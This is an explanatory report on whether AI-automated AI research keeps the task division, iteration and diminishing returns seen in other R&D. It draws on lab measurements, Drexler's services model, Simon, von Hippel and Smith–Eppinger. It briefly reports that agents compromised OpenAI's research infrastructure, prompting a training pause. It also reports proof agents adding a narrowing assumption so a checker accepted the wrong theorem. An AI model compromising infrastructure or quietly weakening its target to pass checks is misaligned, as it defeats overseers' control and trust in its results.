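# Does automated AI research follow the general patterns of research and development?

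## The question and the terms it needs

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better. It includes the ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs and evaluations that go into a new model. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do a large share, and the companies that build the most capable ones want to automate more of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. As early as 1964, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

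Researchers in other fields, such as chemistry and aircraft engineering, split problems into parts, test and revise repeatedly, wait on their slowest steps, and often find that each further gain takes more effort than the last. This report asks whether AI research follows the same patterns when AI does the work. Informed people disagree. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) draws on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It describes some observers who see the first turns of Good's loop in today's laboratories, and others who see a change about as dramatic as the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

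### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn arithmetic better if the easy problems in its training data came before the hard ones. Turning that hunch into a product takes roughly seven steps.

Research starts with an idea and a decision that it is worth pursuing. People still do most of the choosing. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) by type of work, and as of August 2026 high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. But AI suggestions are improving. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test on 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended,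 then judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, these results suggest that the models are improving but don't show whether models or people have better judgement overall.

The next step is to write code, in this case a program that ranks problems by difficulty and changes to the training software. AI writes most of the code at this step. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

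The researcher then tries the idea on a small model, training it once with the reordered data and once without. AI does best in experiments of this size, provided someone has already set the goal and the scoring method. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

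Agents can also design their own experiments. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

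That last difficulty is common, so laboratories repeat a promising result in a larger experiment before they rely on it. Someone has to spread the larger experiment across many machines and watch for failures. Agents increasingly do the watching. Run monitoring and technical help were among the uses of agents that grew most notably at OpenAI between January and August 2026. But agents cannot supply the machines, and OpenAI expects that computing power may limit research more as other obstacles shrink.

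Changes that survive go into the main training run, which produces the full-sized model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that supervising these runs relies on rules of thumb and improvised fixes. In March 2026 they found little data on how well AI helps, though company anecdotes provide some evidence. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken people two or three days.

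The next stage is evaluation, in which researchers test what the new model can do and whether it is dangerous. Language models now grade a great deal of AI output that people once had to judge. Toner and colleagues found this practice throughout AI research, from filtering training data to marking solutions. It saves a lot of labour, but a grader with the same blind spots as the model it evaluates will miss the same faults.

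People still control release, the last step. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. A failed experiment sends the researcher back to the idea, and a surprising evaluation can start a new project. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a company-wide index of how much of the work AI performs. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. As of August,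 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, and it ran none of the work entirely on its own. Claude also did the rating, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Categories this fine are new. The research group Epoch AI found the standard American database of occupations, O*NET, far too coarse for the purpose. O*NET's nearest match to a laboratory researcher includes tasks such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything in the seven steps.

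### Structural and quantitative regularities

AI research might share two kinds of patterns with other research. A structural regularity is a pattern in how people organise research, such as dividing a problem into tasks or repeatedly building and testing. Eric Drexler claims that automated AI research will keep one of these regularities, the division into tasks. A quantitative regularity is a pattern in how much progress a given amount of research yields. The best-known example is diminishing returns.

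The first kind of pattern can hold while the second fails. A laboratory that spends ten days on each of the seven steps takes 70 days per round and completes about five rounds a year. If AI cuts every step to one day, the laboratory still follows the same steps in the same order, with the same tests between them, but it completes about 52 rounds a year. If each round brings as much improvement as before, progress is ten times faster. A forecaster relying on the laboratory's history would have predicted its working methods correctly but underestimated its speed by a factor of ten.

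Conversely, a single AI system might one day go from question to finished model without steps that an outsider could tell apart, and each doubling of performance could still be harder than the last. So showing that AI laboratories still divide their work and run experiments does not establish anything about how fast they will progress.

### The idea production function

Economists who study growth have a compact way to write down the quantitative patterns, the idea production function. In words, the speed at which a technology improves depends on how much research people put in and on how far the technology has already come. In symbols:

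dA/dt = c · A^φ · R^λ

A is the level of the technology. For AI software it could stand for efficiency, so that A doubles when a model reaches the same performance with half the computing power. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is the research input, c is a constant that sets the units, and the two exponents are the terms in dispute.

λ (lambda) measures how much extra research done at the same time adds to speed. If λ is 1, twice the research brings twice the speed. If it is below 1, twice the research brings less than that, perhaps because two teams chase the same result.

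φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. Above zero, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as a better microscope does for a biologist. Below zero, the easy discoveries have gone and the hard ones remain. At exactly 1, a constant amount of research produces constant percentage growth. Anywhere below 1, including most of the range in which old discoveries help, percentage growth slows unless research keeps expanding.

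A small example shows how much these exponents can slow progress. Let λ be 0.5 and φ be −0.5, and suppose one unit of research improves a technology at level 1 by 0.1 a year, or 10%. Quadrupling the research only doubles the speed, to 0.2 a year, because the square root of 4 is 2. When the technology reaches level 4, the negative φ halves that speed to 0.1 a year, which is now growth of only 2.5%. Getting back to 10% would take 64 units of research. Forecasters often combine both exponents into one number, r, which is how many times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In this example, r is one third.

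The formula does not refer to steps or tasks. A laboratory could reorganise itself completely without changing φ or λ, and both could change without any reorganisation.

Automation matters mainly through its effect on R. In most industries, research grows because firms and governments pay for more scientists and equipment. Unlike a better aircraft, a better AI model can help develop its successors, so a rise in A also increases R. Progress could therefore follow a path that no earlier technology took, even if φ and λ keep their historical values.

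### Labour uplift, software progress and acceleration

Claims that AI "speeds up" AI research can refer to three different quantities, and the numbers for them lie far apart.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured a change in uplift in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a newer AI over an older one, on one task with a clear score. Estimates of the gain over working without AI mostly rely on staff's own judgments. In a March 2026 poll of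 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was about four times as much output, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Software progress is the gain in AI capability from better algorithms and training methods, excluding gains from more computing power. Its inputs include researchers' labour and experiment compute, the computing power used to test their ideas.

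Acceleration is an increase in the overall pace of AI progress relative to some earlier period, whether or not automation caused it. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Coding agents did little of the research at that time.

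Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, connects the three quantities by working backwards from a doubling in the rate of overall progress, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic. Capability grows through better software and larger training runs. If each used to contribute one doubling a year, the total was two. To reach four a year with computing power growing as before, software would have to contribute three, triple its earlier rate. Cotra's own estimate of the required software speedup is about two to three times.

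The next step is to infer the gain in labour from the gain in software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Software progress then rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in software progress takes a four- to ninefold gain in labour. After allowing for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up, Cotra estimates a labour uplift of perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold.

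The result depends heavily on the middle assumption. If labour carried a weight of one third instead of one half, the square would become a cube, and the range of four to nine would become eight to 27. Still, as long as research needs computing power as well as people, AI progress will probably speed up by less than the researchers do. On Cotra's figures, AI improves only twice as fast when researchers work ten times faster. An uplift of ten also differs from having ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one. Cotra compares it to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

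### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice because the answer affects how fast AI will improve once AI develops it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that people tend to conflate: whether AI will soon do all of AI R&D, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. Even if AI does all of the R&D, progress may not keep accelerating. Davidson describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable AI. The loop can weaken at any link. For example, extra labour adds little to total effort if experiments need computing power that nobody has, and extra effort adds little capability if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

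Toner and colleagues describe scenarios with very different outcomes. In one, AI's boost to research grows from 20% to tenfold, then to a hundredfold and a thousandfold, as each improvement helps produce the next. In another, AI takes over more and more of the work, but the returns are too small to keep capability rising, and it levels off early. In two others, people remain central to the research, either because some tasks resist automation or because progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do. The first scenario would leave very little time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and work out a response.

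Evidence from inside the laboratories may not show in advance which of these scenarios will happen. Toner and colleagues found that each side can fit the other's best examples into its own view. When an AI system struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, some see a limit to its intelligence, while others see clumsy software that will soon be fixed. When AI takes over more research tasks, some see momentum, while others suspect that those tasks were the easy ones. The record of other fields has the advantage of predating this argument, but it is relevant only if AI research resembles those fields closely enough.

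## Whether research keeps its division into tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, Drexler (2019) makes the fullest argument that automated AI research will resemble other research. He started from the research and development that produces AI systems. Drexler thought other writers on advanced AI, who typically imagined a single artificial mind rewriting itself until it surpassed everyone, had skipped over this process. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many AI systems each perform bounded tasks and together cover everything a single superhuman mind could do. Developing new AI systems is one of these services. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows a simplified version of the model as a diagram. One service might supply a picture of the world, another a plan and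 a third a decision, and the output of each can feed into the others.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler describes research and development as linking the discovery of general principles to the construction of complex systems for particular uses. For example, materials scientists work out how alloys crack, and engineers use the results to build a particular wing. In AI research, likewise, some researchers invent components and training methods that suit many purposes. Others choose from these, combine them with earlier systems, train the result on data for one task, measure how well it works and revise it.

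AI takes over research tasks one at a time, as it becomes good enough at each, much as earlier software tools did. Each task still needs its inputs and has to produce something the next task can use. People can stay in any role, though Drexler expected them to move from technical work towards describing tasks and judging results. He concluded that automation "seems unlikely to obliterate this deep and universal task structure".

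Improvement can still be recursive in this model, because research produces AI systems that can build better AI systems and so improve the research process. But no system has to modify itself. Drexler also saw no good reason to put the whole process inside one opaque system, since developers generally prefer parts they can build and test separately.

In 2025, Drexler restated the case in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, with more historical support. People who built neural networks once had to work out by hand, for every new family of models, the formulas used to adjust the network during training. Software such as Theano automated this work, which let many more people do deep learning. Drexler expects AI to speed up AI research through thousands of tools like this, each making the work slightly easier. He argues that relaxing any one bottleneck brings only a small gain, but that breaking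 all of them would amount to a revolution. Someone or something has to coordinate the tools, but Drexler counts coordination as just another task, so he concludes that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool".

Neither version of the argument proves that research will stay divided into tasks. Drexler observes that it is divided this way now and infers that it will remain so. The argument depends most on the assumption that a job keeps its boundaries when AI takes it over, which could easily be false. For example, a programmer writes instructions for a tester because they are different people, but an agent that writes and tests a program in one session may not need any. So it matters why researchers divided the work this way.

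### Why researchers divide their work

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave the classic explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), with a parable about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the group he is working on.

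Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a piece. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces: 100 small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself. He gets through any one of them without a call about 90% of the time. Tempus has to add 1,000 pieces in a row, and he succeeds about four times in 100,000 attempts. If p is the chance of a call and n the number of pieces in an assembly, the average number of pieces a watchmaker adds before finishing that assembly is:

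((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

This comes to about 10.6 pieces per assembly for Hora, or 1,174 for the whole watch, and about 2.3 million for Tempus. At one piece a minute, Hora makes a watch in 20 hours and Tempus needs more than four years of nonstop work. Simon quickly estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, but the exact ratio is closer to 2,000.

The gap depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

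| Chance of a call per piece | Pieces Hora adds per watch | Pieces Tempus adds per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,174 | 2,316,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,116 | 1,720 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 1,052 |

Tempus is slightly faster in the last row, because Hora spends time joining groups and almost nobody phones. This weakens the use of the watchmakers to argue that research will always stay divided. If AI agents make few enough mistakes and can work long enough without losing their place, this particular reason for dividing the work goes away.

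Simon gave another example that does not depend on interruptions. A safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who learns nothing until the door opens has to try about 50 billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries. In research, the equivalent of a click is a test of one part, such as a small experiment that shows whether a change to the training data helps before anyone changes the rest of the system. Even a faster and more careful burglar needs the clicks, so this reason for dividing a problem applies to any worker, however capable.

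Clicks are possible only if each part can be right or wrong more or less independently of the others. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly inside each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them, the temperature inside each room evens out over a few hours, almost regardless of the room next door. Over several days the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures. Simon thought most complex systems in nature and society are nearly decomposable, because a system that has to come together all at once seldom has time to form.

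Tasks in a research project are less separate than that. *Task Partitioning* (von Hippel, 1990) recommends dividing a project so that work on one task is unlikely to require new problem-solving in another. Two firms can sensibly split the design of an aircraft into the body and the engine, because most details of an engine have little effect on the body. If one firm designed the front half of the aircraft and the other designed the back half, almost every decision about the shape of the front would force a change in the back. Similarly, two decorators should not each design half a room, unless they work for a hotel chain whose strict formula leaves no problems that involve both halves.

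Companies don't always choose the boundaries between tasks this carefully. Von Hippel found that some followed tradition, for example by designing an aircraft body as a row of cylinders because the firm had always done so. Automation could remove a boundary like that, since the problem itself doesn't require it.

Other boundaries between tasks exist because it takes people time and effort to brief one another. Members of a laboratory talk less when they sit far apart or belong to different groups. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, adds that technical information is often hard to transfer, so people tend to solve a problem where the information already is. An AI agent can read another agent's complete records in seconds. AI will probably erode the boundaries that come from slow communication, while those that follow the structure of the problem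 are more likely to remain.

Work is also divided because one worker can hold only so much in mind. Simon wrote in 1973, in a passage von Hippel quotes, that organisations have to divide decisions because their processors, "whether humans or computers", are very limited compared with the problems they face. A more capable processor can handle more before the work has to be divided, but a large enough problem will still exceed its capacity.

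### When one network replaces many parts

End-to-end training looks like a direct counterexample to Drexler. Older speech recognisers had separate modules to pick out sounds, match sounds to words, and estimate which words belonged together, and engineers built and tuned each one. With end-to-end training, a single network learns the whole path from recording to text. Nobody designs the steps in between, so the work of building the old modules disappears.

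Drexler saw this objection in 2019 and doubted that the method would scale to very broad systems. Driving and witty conversation need different data and measures of success, so training one undifferentiated network for both seemed implausible to him. He also thought narrow skills learned in depth would make a broad system more robust. A network that learned about people only from driving data might misjudge a child chasing a ball, which is more common in playgrounds than on roads.

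AI products have fewer visible parts than Drexler expected. One language model now holds conversations, writes software and proves theorems, and developers did not have to build a separate component for each. But von Hippel had already pointed out that the parts of a product need not match the parts of the work behind it, and the work behind AI products is still divided into tasks.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model with 111 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. After the general training, Cohere taught the model to follow instructions and then trained six copies of it, each on a different speciality: code, safety, mathematics, multiple languages, long documents, or answering from supplied sources. Cohere merged the six by combining their parameters into one model. It then used reinforcement learning to make six more specialists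 from that model, and merged those as well. A final round of training improved the writing style. Customers receive one model, but contributors inside Cohere worked on the specialities in parallel and chose methods to suit each one. For example, a program can check answers in mathematics and code, while safety training relied on comparisons between pairs of answers.

Cohere described this as the first large-scale attempt of its kind and contrasted it with the usual practice of training a single model in sequence. Others have since used similar methods. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist models, trained in parallel for areas such as coding and office work, which then teach a single released model. That model generates answers, and each specialist corrects those in its field. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), developers of the most advanced models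 increasingly train specialists independently and then combine them.

There may be a good reason to train specialists separately. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) compares a model merged from four specialists with one generalist, using the same total amount of training text. The merged model solved 54% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, and the generalist solved 37%. This is one comparison on a fairly small model, so it doesn't show which method is better in general. Separate training can also cause problems. *Branch and Consolidate* points out that specialists that go through several stages of training can drift far from the model that is supposed to absorb them. This is the kind of problem von Hippel described, in which work on one side of a boundary between tasks causes trouble on the other.

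End-to-end training changed the tasks. Engineers no longer build separate modules for sounds and words, and now divide the work by subject and training stage. Cohere also divided the preparation for its main training run into filtering the data and testing different mixtures on smaller models. Drexler's prediction about the work has held up better than the prediction about the product.

### When one agent can do every job

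Drexler also expected developers to automate research with diverse, specialised tools. But Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to its general-purpose Claude models. Since the same model can write a program, trace a crash and propose the next experiment, the reason for dividing the work is less obvious.

One mathematical physics project that used AI agents still had to divide its work into tasks. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) set out to have agents translate a theorem about quantum states into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They first asked an orchestrator (an agent that directs other agents) to prove the theorem without giving it any literature, and it proved only a simple special case. The full theorem depended on a large body of other mathematics, and no single agent session could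 reliably keep track of the source papers, the existing code, the state of the proof and the intended theorem all at once. So they split the project into smaller files and bounded tasks, which the orchestrator assigned. A shared plan that grew to 150 pages kept the pieces consistent. The core of the finished proof is about 62,000 lines long.

A model with a larger working memory might not have needed so many pieces, but the project also ran into a problem that more memory might not solve. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove and much narrower. Lean accepted the proof because it was correct. The human reviewers noticed that it proved the wrong theorem, but by then many later results depended on the assumption. Once told what was wrong, the agents could repair the damage on their own. Lu and colleagues needed a separate reviewer because the prover,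 however capable, had lost track of the theorem it was meant to prove.

Teams that try to automate whole studies mostly divide them into familiar tasks. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) has specialist agents for the main stages of machine-learning work, including one that reads a paper and extracts its methods and targets. An orchestrator does light work itself and calls a specialist as a tool when a step needs more concentrated effort. *pAI/MSc* (2026) lists more than a dozen roles, with different agents to propose a mathematical claim, prove it and check the proof. In *RSI-Master* (2026), a system for autonomous model improvement, each experiment belongs to exactly one worker, and reviewers check the worker's conclusions against both its summary and the original records.

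These examples support Drexler, but with some caution, because the systems were designed by people. Designers who have spent their careers in laboratories may reproduce a laboratory's division of tasks out of habit, as the firm did with its cylinders.

The roles also differ from Drexler's specialised tools because the same model can fill all of them. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes an orchestrator and eight specialists that worked on the spectra of stars. It notes that specialisation here means different tasks and tools, and does not imply different models or independent judgements, so an agent that reviews another's work may share its blind spots. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) addresses this problem with models from different companies. An OpenAI model does the research, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviews it from a copy of the draft, reruns the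 study and checks that the plans came before the results. Either model could probably do both jobs, but the designers separate them because a researcher is a poor judge of its own work.

However, fixed roles can make teams perform worse. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 problems, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips or writing a formal proof. Their main teams had ten agents with no manager or assigned roles, only a shared forum. These flat teams usually beat the same number of agents working alone. The researchers also tested teams in which one agent assigned the work and collected the reports, and the others could not talk to each other. On three problems where they report the comparison in detail, the managed teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents. On one of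 the three, a groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 out of 100, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Workers in managed teams lost time waiting for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

This is good evidence against copying a human organisation chart, but weaker evidence against dividing research into tasks, because each problem in the experiment was already a single task. People had chosen the problem and supplied a program to score every attempt, and nobody had to fit different components together at the end. Giving ten agents fixed roles within such a problem may divide the work further than is useful. Even so, some coordination appeared without a manager. On the groundwater problem, after one agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates started doing the same.

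OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger effort, again in mathematics. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that they can and others to prove that they cannot. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the staff moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution. They later used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer 88 hours after the start, and a different model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check.

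Some of this is ordinary task decomposition. Finding the proof and formalising it were separate jobs, with a clear hand-over between them. Giving groups different versions of the problem is closer to making several attempts at the same goal, since a proof of any one version would settle the prize question and the proofs didn't have to be combined. OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work on the winning proof. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, but that count doesn't show whether they were organised into anything like departments.

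In all of these projects except the flat teams, someone or something had to decide who did what. At OpenAI, people made the largest of those decisions. That may change soon. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Cherny put Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward" the fourth, at which Claude starts most of the agents. Reaching the fourth step would fit Drexler's view of coordination as another task to automate. It would also mean that people no longer choose the boundaries between tasks, and AI may find divisions that no human manager would have thought of.

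### The dispute over Drexler's model

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged having expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single general technology had turned out to provide many of them. This weakened a 2019 argument that broad ability in one system would be too complex to be worth building. But Drexler also thought that generality can support the model by making specialisation easier, since a general system can be adapted to a narrow role with a little extra training or a paragraph of instructions. The research teams of 2026 largely fit this view.

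Critics tend to accept the description of current practice but doubt that it will last. Their main argument is that unified agents are so attractive that someone will build them. An investor may want an agent that earns money by any legal means it can find, with little supervision, and a collection of bounded services does not offer that. Critics also expect a single system with all the relevant information to act faster than several systems that have to share it. In a war, a rival with the faster system could force everyone else to adopt one too. Drexler agrees that someone will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it, but denies that they are necessary for rapid progress in AI.

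The argument from speed seems weaker for research than for war. A commander may gain from deciding a second sooner, but an AI researcher often waits hours or days for an experiment to finish, and a brief hand-over between agents adds little to that wait. The argument would be stronger if experiments became very short, or if a project needed so many hand-overs that the delays added up, as they did for the managed teams in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

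Defenders of the services model argue mainly from the need for testing. Engineers want to know that the system they install is the one that passed its tests, and they cannot know this if the system keeps rewriting itself. They can test a stable component once and use it in many places. This is a sound reason to separate development from use and to withhold some tests from the system being tested. It is a much weaker reason to use a separate agent for each stage of research, because a laboratory could let one agent take an idea from first hunch to trained model and still send the result to an independent evaluator.

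## Trial, test and revision

An independent evaluator is of little use unless the developers change something when a model fails. Research in most fields involves many such revisions. The first design is usually wrong somewhere, a test shows where, and the next design is a bit better. If AI research keeps this pattern when AI does the work, its speed will depend on how long each round takes and how many rounds a project needs.

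### Why research loops back

Engineers work with incomplete information, so they have to learn from what goes wrong and revise their designs. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), first criticised the "linear model" of innovation for leaving out this feedback, and they wanted to replace it. In that model, which people often assume, scientists discover something, engineers develop it into a product, a factory makes it and salespeople sell it, with no return to an earlier step. Boeing's 707 did better than the rival Douglas DC-8 partly because it came out earlier, and perhaps more because Boeing quickly corrected its first misjudgements about the plane's size and range.

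Their second complaint was that innovation seldom starts with new science. Someone who wants a better carburettor first asks whether they already know of a device that would do the job. Then they ask colleagues, search the literature and talk to experts. They turn to research last, if at all, because it is slow and expensive. In 1986 nobody had an acceptable theory of why a bicycle with a rider stays upright, though bicycle makers had been improving their machines for a century.

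Kline and Rosenberg proposed a chain-linked model with five paths. The first, the central chain, runs from a design through testing and production to the market. The second consists of feedback links from each step to earlier ones, and from users to the next design. The third connects every step to existing knowledge and, when that isn't enough, to new research. The fourth, which is rare, leads directly from a scientific discovery to a new kind of product, such as the laser. The fifth leads from products back to science, as when the microscope made Pasteur's work possible. AI research has all five, and the fifth is unusually short because a new coding agent can start developing its successor immediately.

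The amount of trial and revision depends on how well theory predicts results. Engineers can calculate most of a design in advance when the science is good enough. Otherwise, they make their best guess, build it, test it, redesign it and test it again. Kline and Rosenberg called this "guided empiricism" and gave new alloys, drugs and the combustion chambers of jet engines as examples. AI research mostly works this way too. Researchers can't predict from theory whether a language model will learn arithmetic better from easy problems first, so they train one and test it.

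Kline and Rosenberg considered fast rounds of trial, test and revision critical in this kind of work. They warned that the separate departments that suit mass production can hinder it, which is a reason to let one AI agent handle several stages. They also warned against detailed planning, because innovators tend to solve one problem and then discover another behind it, much as a climber mistakes one shoulder of a mountain after another for the summit.

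Trial, test and revision continue after a product exists. American power stations burned seven pounds of coal for each kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1910 and less than 0.9 pounds in the 1960s. The change came from hotter boilers, better alloys and many other small, little-known improvements rather than from a single invention.

### The arithmetic of rework

Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, worked out how much all this going back costs. Their article appeared in *Management Science* in 1997. They treated a project as a set of linked tasks, in which finishing one task forces the team to repeat part of the others. The repeated work then causes further repeats, usually smaller ones, until the design settles. Adding up all the rounds gives

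total work = u + Au + A²u + A³u + … = (I − A)⁻¹u

Here u is the list of tasks, each counted as one full pass. Each entry in the table A gives the share of one task that the team has to repeat after a full pass through another. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The result is the total number of passes through each task, which the team can multiply by the length of a pass to get the time spent on that task.

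Suppose a project has only two tasks, design and testing. Each takes a week, and work on either one creates half as much rework on the other. The first round takes two weeks of work, the second takes one, the third takes half a week, and so on. The total approaches four weeks, equivalent to two full passes through each task.

AI could shorten this by speeding up design or by reducing rework. If it makes design ten times faster, two passes through design take 0.2 weeks and two passes through testing still take two weeks, for a total of 2.2 weeks. If it instead halves the rework, so that each task sends back a quarter of its work, the team needs only 1.33 passes through each task and finishes in about 2.7 weeks. Doing both cuts the total to about 1.5 weeks.

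Making design ten times faster saves more time in this example, but halving the rework saves more when each task sends back more than about 62% of its work. At 90%, the project takes 20 weeks. Faster design cuts that to 11 weeks, while halving the rework cuts it to 3.6. If the tasks send back all of their work, the project never ends. Smith and Eppinger interpreted that case as a set of requirements that no design can meet, or a team that refuses to compromise.

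Speed can also cause rework. In the original example, suppose the faster designer is careless, so that each pass through design creates 0.9 passes of extra testing instead of 0.5. The total rises from 2.2 weeks to 3.7, and most of the gain from a tenfold speed-up disappears. Counts of lines of code, such as Anthropic's, don't measure this rework.

Real projects have many more links. Smith and Eppinger's simplest illustration is a camera with four linked tasks, and the team goes through the viewfinder design almost 3.8 times before it settles. They also studied brake design at General Motors, where 28 design parameters were so interdependent that engineers had to settle them together. The engineers thought that noise, pulsation and wear caused most of their repeated work, but the calculation pointed to stopping distance, especially how quickly the car slows and how hard the driver has to press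 the pedal.

That result rests on rough numbers, because Smith and Eppinger scored each link as 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05 based on engineers' descriptions. They also assumed that the tasks and links stay the same throughout a project, which is reasonable for brakes but, as they said, less reasonable for a rapidly changing technology. For AI research, the formula is therefore more useful for identifying what matters than for forecasting how long a project will take.

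### Experience curves

The rework formula covers one project. Over decades, the revisions from many projects add up to an experience curve, which shows how the cost of a product falls as people make more of it. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, introduced the idea in 1936. According to what people now call Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles:

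c = c₁ · y^−α

In this formula, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, y is the total number produced so far, and α (alpha) sets how fast the cost falls. A typical value for α is about 0.32, which means that each doubling of total production cuts the cost of a unit by 20%. If the 100th unit costs $100, the 200th costs $80 and the 400th costs $64. The cost halves when total production reaches about 8.6 times its earlier level.

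*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright measured only improvements in how a fixed design was made. Later researchers applied his curve to products whose designs kept changing. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well the curve predicts. They collected between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted several formulas to the data before it, and checked the formulas' predictions against the data after it.

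Wright's law gave the most accurate predictions. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year regardless of production volume, was almost as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

Nagy and colleagues explained why two such different ideas perform almost equally well. In almost every industry they studied, production grew roughly exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 20% every five years, and no one can tell from the data whether production or time caused the drop.

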